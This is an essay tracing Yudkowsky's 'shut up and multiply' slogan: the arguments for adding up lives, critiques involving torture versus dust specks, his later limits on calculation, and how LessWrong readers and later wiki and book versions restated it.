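Yudkowsky gave two arguments for aggregation, the adding up of benefits or harms to different people into one total. The first starts from the preference for saving more lives. Suppose someone with $100 could spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece, for a total of 25,000. Spending all $100 on one effort that saves 50,000 lives would save twice as many people. Anyone who prefers the larger total has to take it into account when deciding how to spend each $20.

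This rules out one way of discounting numbers, but not all of them. A rescuer might value saving one life at 1, two lives at 1.5 and three lives at 1.75. If she starts the count afresh with each rescue, she will prefer two rescues of one person each (1 + 1 = 2) to one rescue of three people (1.75), and one more person will die. Yudkowsky's argument applies to her. But if she applies her scale to the total number of lives saved, she will save the three, because 1.75 is more than 1.5. She will then always prefer saving more lives to fewer, even though she doesn't value them in proportion to their number.

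The difference shows up when there is risk. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, she values the gamble at 0.875 and saves the one. Someone who multiplies values the gamble at 1.5 lives and takes it. Both prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, so that preference can't be used to decide which of them is right.

The second argument adds the missing premise that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people exist. Yudkowsky had also needed this premise for the choice between 400 and 500 lives. If it is right, saving the second and third lives each adds as much value as saving the first.

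He supported this with the eight sick children. If the other seven made helping the first less valuable, he asked, why wouldn't the billions of other children in the world do the same? How could 1,329,342,410 happy children be better than 1,329,342,409, but seven more be worse? This is a good argument against anyone who thinks eight children are worth less than one, but not against the rescuer in the example, for whom each extra life always adds something. She would also save a stranger regardless of what was happening on the far side of the planet, as long as it required no risk or sacrifice. She disagrees with Yudkowsky only about how much to risk or give up for one more life.

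The economist John Harsanyi had published a stronger argument in 1955. He proved that if individuals and an impartial observer all follow expected utility theory, and the observer is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the observer must value outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Like the example of the daughter among the 500, the rescuer's choice shows why this is attractive. By saving one of three people at random, she gives each a 33% chance of living. The gamble would give each a 50% chance, so all three would reject her choice.

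### Putting a price on a life

In "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky had written that people also resist multiplication because they treat some values, such as human lives, as sacred. He wrote that they respond with indignation when someone proposes trading a sacred value for an unsacred one, such as money, and sometimes want to punish whoever proposed it. He named no study, but his description fits the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

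In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million to save a dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him for choosing the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

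Yudkowsky's favourite anecdote was about a team of researchers who calculated a project's cost per life saved and recommended it to a government agency as good value. The agency rejected their report, saying that nobody could put a dollar value on human life, and then decided not to carry out the project. In 2008 Yudkowsky said he couldn't give a citation because his books were packed. *Feeling Moral*, the later book version of the post, also gives no source. The anecdote is best read as an illustration, since the agency may have had other reasons for its decision.

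The reasoning behind the anecdote holds whether or not the agency is real. *The value of a life* presents it as a dialogue in which Bob insists that life has no price, and Alice answers that spending without a consistent price lets people die who could have been saved. If one programme saves a life for every $1 million and another for every $5 million, moving $5 million from the second to the first saves five people instead of one. The price here is the cost of saving one more person with the money available. Bob can agree to use it and still believe that a life is worth far more.

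### Why no value gets absolute priority

Yudkowsky also compared what people say about sacred values with what they do. They insist that no amount of money is worth a life, then drive an extra mile to save $10, and they say the same about health but choose the cheapest insurance. He thought people refuse such trades partly because even tiny quantities sound worth considering once someone has put them into words, and partly because conditional rules look weak. If the law allowed torture in some cases, he wrote, the government would abuse the exception. An unconditional refusal signals trustworthiness, since someone who offers to trade sounds as if they are planning to betray you. Tetlock's results fit this well, since participants thought less of the administrator for hesitating even when he saved the boy.

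One reader replied that an unconditional rule against trading lives for money might have the best consequences if people would badly abuse any exception. The reader didn't think such a rule was practical. Even if it were, the reason to adopt it would be its results, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's view of what matters.

Taken literally, the refusal to trade gives life lexical priority over money, meaning that any chance of saving a life outweighs any sum. Yudkowsky's example was someone who would give up $1,000 for a 0.0000000001% chance of saving a life. At one chance in a trillion, that implies a price of a quadrillion dollars per life, several times the world's annual output. He observed that we reject this policy every time we sneeze without calling a doctor.

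His general argument extended Peter Norvig's point about Asimov's robots. If protecting life always took priority over some lower value, the lower value would never affect a decision, because almost every action slightly changes somebody's risk of death. Even thinking about the lower value would be wrong, because that time could go to the higher one. Yudkowsky concluded that any value worth thinking about must be worth trading off against every other.

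If a defender of priority ignored risks below some threshold, say one in a million, an official following that rule could take ten million separate risks of about that size, each to a different person, and disregard all of the roughly ten deaths she should expect. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing against strict priority, but it doesn't work against a ceiling on the harm from specks, because someone who believes in a ceiling can still accept a tiny risk of torture to prevent a speck.

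### Lives and music

"When lives are at stake," Yudkowsky wrote, "I shut up and multiply." He didn't want to multiply everywhere. He wrote that music means more than the pleasure it gives, and he cared about how it was made as well as the result. He would rather people composed it than machines without feelings, so that someone could have the joy of composing.

A later reader objected that Yudkowsky never explained why the journey should stop mattering when lives are at stake. The distinction does look arbitrary as he stated it, and it leaves out his own best-known example, the choice between torture and specks, in which nobody dies. He told a commenter that he had been careful to choose a case without killing.

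Yudkowsky gave a better rule at the end of the post, where he called himself a utilitarian at least when he was doing something "overwhelmingly more important than my own feelings about it". This rule explains the exception for music and also applies to the torture choice. It gives a rescuer good reason to ignore her own discomfort with a plan. But a reader who chooses the specks may be judging how bad the outcome is for the torture victim, and the rule gives no reason to set that judgement aside.

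Another reader thought that Yudkowsky liked both the warm feeling of helping and mathematical proportion, and that "shut up and multiply" only stated that he liked proportion more. Yudkowsky answered that he started from a wish to save as many lives as possible. He said he had then used many intuitions to reason that, with limited resources, any method that doesn't add up lives will save fewer of them.

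That reply is fair when the aim is to save lives and the question is how. Someone who shares that aim and learns that following their feelings would save one child instead of eight has a reason to overrule those feelings, however strong they are. The choice between torture and specks involves no such shared aim, so Yudkowsky had to rely on the claim that harms to different people add up in proportion to their number, which is the intuition Gowder had asked him to defend.

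## How readers received the slogan and how it was later restated

Most of the first comments on "Circular Altruism" were about lives and dust specks, but several readers commented on the phrase itself. One proposed "Shut up and Multiply" as a tagline for Overcoming Bias. A later commenter pictured a crowd of 100 people and then one of 1,000, found that the second seemed only about three times as large, and took this as a reason to follow the advice. Ben Jones was happy to "shut up and multiply lives by probabilities" but refused to do the same with specks.

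According to *All of Lee's Comments + Replies*, the critic who misquoted the slogan as "shut up and calculate" was Lee, who dismissed it as sloganeering. He thought a 99% chance of saving 1,000 people was clearly better than saving one person for certain, but it was not clear to him that saving one person for certain is morally equivalent to a 50% chance of saving two. He wrote that models should fit the facts, and that Yudkowsky had responded to a bad fit by urging people to live up to the model.

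Another reader answered that Yudkowsky was describing how people should judge, not how they actually do. That is true, but a theory of how people should judge also needs support, and Yudkowsky conceded a few days later that this support has to come from intuitions. Lee's coin flip is only a weak objection to the slogan, because both options save one person on average, so someone who multiplies can choose the certain rescue without saving fewer people in expectation. A later reply to Lee suggested using moral feeling as a tiebreaker in that case.

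One reader thought turning emotional situations into probabilities was a real and interesting problem, but that telling people to shut up and multiply was a bad way to approach it. Faced with a choice between torture and a googolplex of specks, this reader would say the situation could never happen, or swear at whoever was forcing the choice.

A commenter called Roland bet 10 "credibility units" that Yudkowsky would publicly admit he was wrong, and another reader took the bet. Roland seems to have lost, since there is no sign that Yudkowsky ever did. But Yudkowsky soon warned against some uses of calculation, and the later book version of the post omits the torture example.

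### The limits Yudkowsky added

An early commenter had warned that this kind of reasoning was dangerous wherever outcomes are too complex to model, which includes much of morality. Yudkowsky gave a related warning in October 2008, in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that people run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution gave us a tendency to seize power while sincerely believing it is for everyone's good. He therefore distrusted people's calculations that cheating or killing would help the group. He wrote that an artificial mind without this flaw would be right to murder one innocent person in the philosophers' thought experiment where that is the only way to save five. He refused to extend that answer to himself, because he thought no human could be sure enough of the stated facts.

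A week later, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky defended rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. He argued that someone who concludes they should rob banks for the greater good is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception. He compared exceptions to winning lottery tickets, which exist but nobody can justify buying. He added that some kinds of action, especially self-deception, occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered.

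Part of this is just multiplication with another factor, the chance that the reasoning is right. Suppose a murder would save ten people if the murderer's reasoning is right, but such reasoning is right only one time in twenty. On average, the murder then saves half a person and kills one. Yudkowsky expected readers to say they could include this correction in the calculation, and he replied that the reasoning behind the correction might be corrupted too. His reply restricts the slogan considerably, because it means people should stop calculating in some situations where lives are at stake.

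Yudkowsky was unsure whether any such rule could be absolute. During the Second World War, saboteurs who sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme decided not to warn a watchman who had helped them, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky hoped never to face such a choice, but he wrote that he couldn't say a word against the saboteurs' decision.

A reader of *Ethical Injunctions* asked whether it was time to revisit torture and dust specks. Someone replied that the matter was settled, but another commenter disagreed, predicting that at least 30% of the forum's established users would still choose the specks in early 2012. The reader's question was fair, because we have to accept the facts of the torture case on trust, just as we do in the murder case. Yudkowsky can consistently answer the torture case and decline to answer the murder case if the torture case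 is only about which outcome is worse, but then his answer doesn't imply that a human being should torture anyone.

In January 2008 Yudkowsky had called it selfish to help others for the warm feeling it brings. On 1 April 2009, in "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately", he allowed for that feeling, which he called a "fuzzy", and distinguished it from a "utilon", a unit of utility. He advised a new billionaire to buy the feeling by giving $10,000 to a struggling student, to buy status by giving $100,000 to a fashionable prize, and then to choose the main charity by cold calculation. He argued that a gift aimed at warm feeling, status and utility together achieves none of them well.

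The essayist Brian Tomasik discussed this advice three days later in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"* (2009), a post on the utilitarian forum Felicifia. He wrote that it might be too much to demand that people "shut up and multiply" with every last cent. He didn't explain the phrase, so he evidently expected people outside LessWrong to understand it. He thought that giving 95% of a budget to the causes with the highest expected value, and 5% to causes whose benefits the donor could see, would be nearly as good as giving it all to the highest-value causes. He later admitted that he might do this himself, because it was hard to live with a probability above 99.9% that his efforts would make no difference.

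Yudkowsky also had trouble with small chances of enormous benefits. In "The Lifespan Dilemma" (September 2009), a trustworthy being offers you an 80% chance of an immensely long life and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. It then repeatedly offers to make the life incomparably longer if you let it reduce your chance of getting it by about one part in a million. Each trade looks good if twice as much life is always twice as valuable, but after about 14 million trades, your chance of surviving the hour is less than one in a million.

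He wrote that he found this conclusion much harder to accept than the torture. The argument for it has the same structure as his ladder, in which a series of attractive steps leads to a terrible result. A limit on how good a life can be would stop the trades, much as a limit on the total harm from specks would block the steps of the ladder. His difficulty makes it easier to sympathise with readers who accepted every step from the torture to the specks and still couldn't accept the result.

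By 2013, Yudkowsky was rejecting "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts" when thinking about human extinction. In an essay on Pascal's wager (the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God), he argued that if one problem has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's future, there should be another with a better chance and equally high stakes.

### A catchphrase on LessWrong

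*Shut Up and Multiply*, GreaterWrong's copy of LessWrong's page on the slogan, lists and dates many of the posts that took it up. In "Circular Altruism vs. Personal Preference" (26 October 2009), Vladimir Nesov imagined a rare disease that is fatal unless an unpleasant test catches it. Someone might reasonably skip the test if the chance of having the disease is one in two million. But if six billion people reason the same way, about 3,000 of them die, so everyone feels obliged to take the test for the sake of others, which leaves them all worse off by their own standards. The mistake is to multiply the deaths without multiplying the unpleasantness of the test.

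Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, raised a harder problem in "Shut Up and Divide?" (9 February 2010). Yudkowsky had started from his concern for one person and multiplied it by the number of people. Dai had instead started from his limited concern for humanity as a whole, divided it by the number of people, and concluded that he should care very little about any particular stranger. Both methods remove scope insensitivity, and Dai asked what could justify choosing one over the other.

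Arithmetic alone can't settle whether to multiply or divide. Someone who divides can still value every life equally, and will prefer saving 450 people on average to saving 400. They can also agree with Yudkowsky about torture and dust specks, because reducing all concern for strangers by the same factor doesn't change which harm to strangers is worse. The two methods give different answers about how much of your own money and time to give up for other people. Yudkowsky needs a reason to trust the strong feeling for one person over the weak feeling for billions before the slogan can support a demanding duty to give.

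A later commenter thought dividing was a useful defence against being overwhelmed by very large numbers, and that multiplying was safe only between similar things. For example, someone who calculates that they should work very hard to earn money for charity may stagnate and achieve less, because the calculation left out how enjoyable work helps personal growth.

A 2010 parody replaced lives with paperclips, LessWrong's standard example of a worthless goal. The example comes from a thought experiment about a machine whose only aim is to make more of them. The parody's point is fair, since multiplying works equally well whatever you decide to count.

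On 7 May 2010, the slogan appeared in the title of a post on the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what probability someone should assign to a coin toss after waking from an experiment. People who agree to trust the mathematics can still disagree about which numbers to use, and the post drew 358 comments.

In "Put Yourself in Manual Mode (aka Shut Up and Multiply)" (27 March 2011), Luke Muehlhauser recommended a short talk by Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who compares moral thinking to a camera. Quick emotional reactions are the automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations, and deliberate reasoning is the manual mode, which is better for unfamiliar ones. Greene's comparison gives feelings a larger role than the slogan does, because a good photographer uses both modes. One complaint about the slogan's wording was that newcomers thought it was about having children.

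### The book version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's charity, published his posts in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. "Circular Altruism" became *Feeling Moral*, which keeps the choice between 400 and 500 lives, the speeches about sacred values and both uses of "shut up and multiply", but drops the torture, the dust specks and all the steps between them. The title had to change because the new version no longer contains anything circular. LessWrong's one-line summary of the original, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Circular Altruism*, had mentioned only circular preferences, not the slogan.

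*Feeling Moral* replaces the torture and the specks with a choice between preventing a googolplex of people from getting hiccups and preventing "sadistic mutant sharks" from slowly tearing one person apart. Some of the changes answer complaints from 2008, when one reader said that the word "torture" made people irrational and others objected that a speck does zero harm. Readers of the book choose which harm to prevent, so they don't have to imagine condoning torture, and its conclusion applies only to people who "assign any negative value to hiccups".

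The argument, however, is weaker. The book replaces the ladder with a one-sentence claim that "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence" some number of hiccups must rival the shark attack. This is false because, as with specks, the total harm from hiccups could have a ceiling lower than the harm of the shark attack, and someone who believes this breaks no rule of expected utility theory. The ladder didn't prove that such a person is incoherent either, but it did show what else they would have to believe, and the book leaves that out.

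The new version also adds examples from ordinary life. Someone could raise $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant, or spend the same money on mosquito nets and prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 each. This example supports the slogan much better than the sharks do, because readers need only believe that saving 200 children is better than saving one person. Another example is the choice between spending $50 on a console game and giving it to charity. That choice depends on how much we owe to strangers, the question Dai had raised.

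### The wiki entry

LessWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply* restates the command as the skill of accepting the result of an expected utility calculation over your first intuition when you can tell that the intuition, rather than the calculation, is probably at fault. Even a correct calculation may conflict with intuition because of scope neglect, framing effects and other biases. The entry contrasts this skill with "do the math, then go with your gut", in which the calculation informs your decision but you finally decide by feeling. It advises anyone unsure which method applies to go with their gut until they have more experience.

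In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky had told all his readers to multiply, whatever their feelings. An older LessWrong glossary was closer to this version. It described trusting the mathematics, even when it feels wrong, as a key skill. Its only condition was that the relevant quantities can be calculated.

Yudkowsky probably wrote much of the current entry. The edit history of *Shut Up and Multiply* on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site that shares LessWrong's wiki, shows that he added 653 characters and removed 306 on 17 April 2021. The only later changes to the text were two small typo corrections, in August and September. The entry has about 940 characters of prose, so his additions could make up more than two thirds of it. But several other people had edited the page, and any particular sentence may be theirs.

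The entry's advice works well for the choice between 400 and 500 lives, because someone who switches plans when the wording changes has good evidence that their intuition is at fault. The advice is much less helpful with torture and dust specks, an application the entry itself calls "quite contentious". The entry reports the charge of circular preferences as "a claim", without endorsing it, and links to two of Yudkowsky's critics. On the entry's advice, a reader who studies the ladder and still can't tell whether the intuition or the calculation is wrong should follow their intuition, which for most readers in 2007 and 2008 meant choosing the specks.
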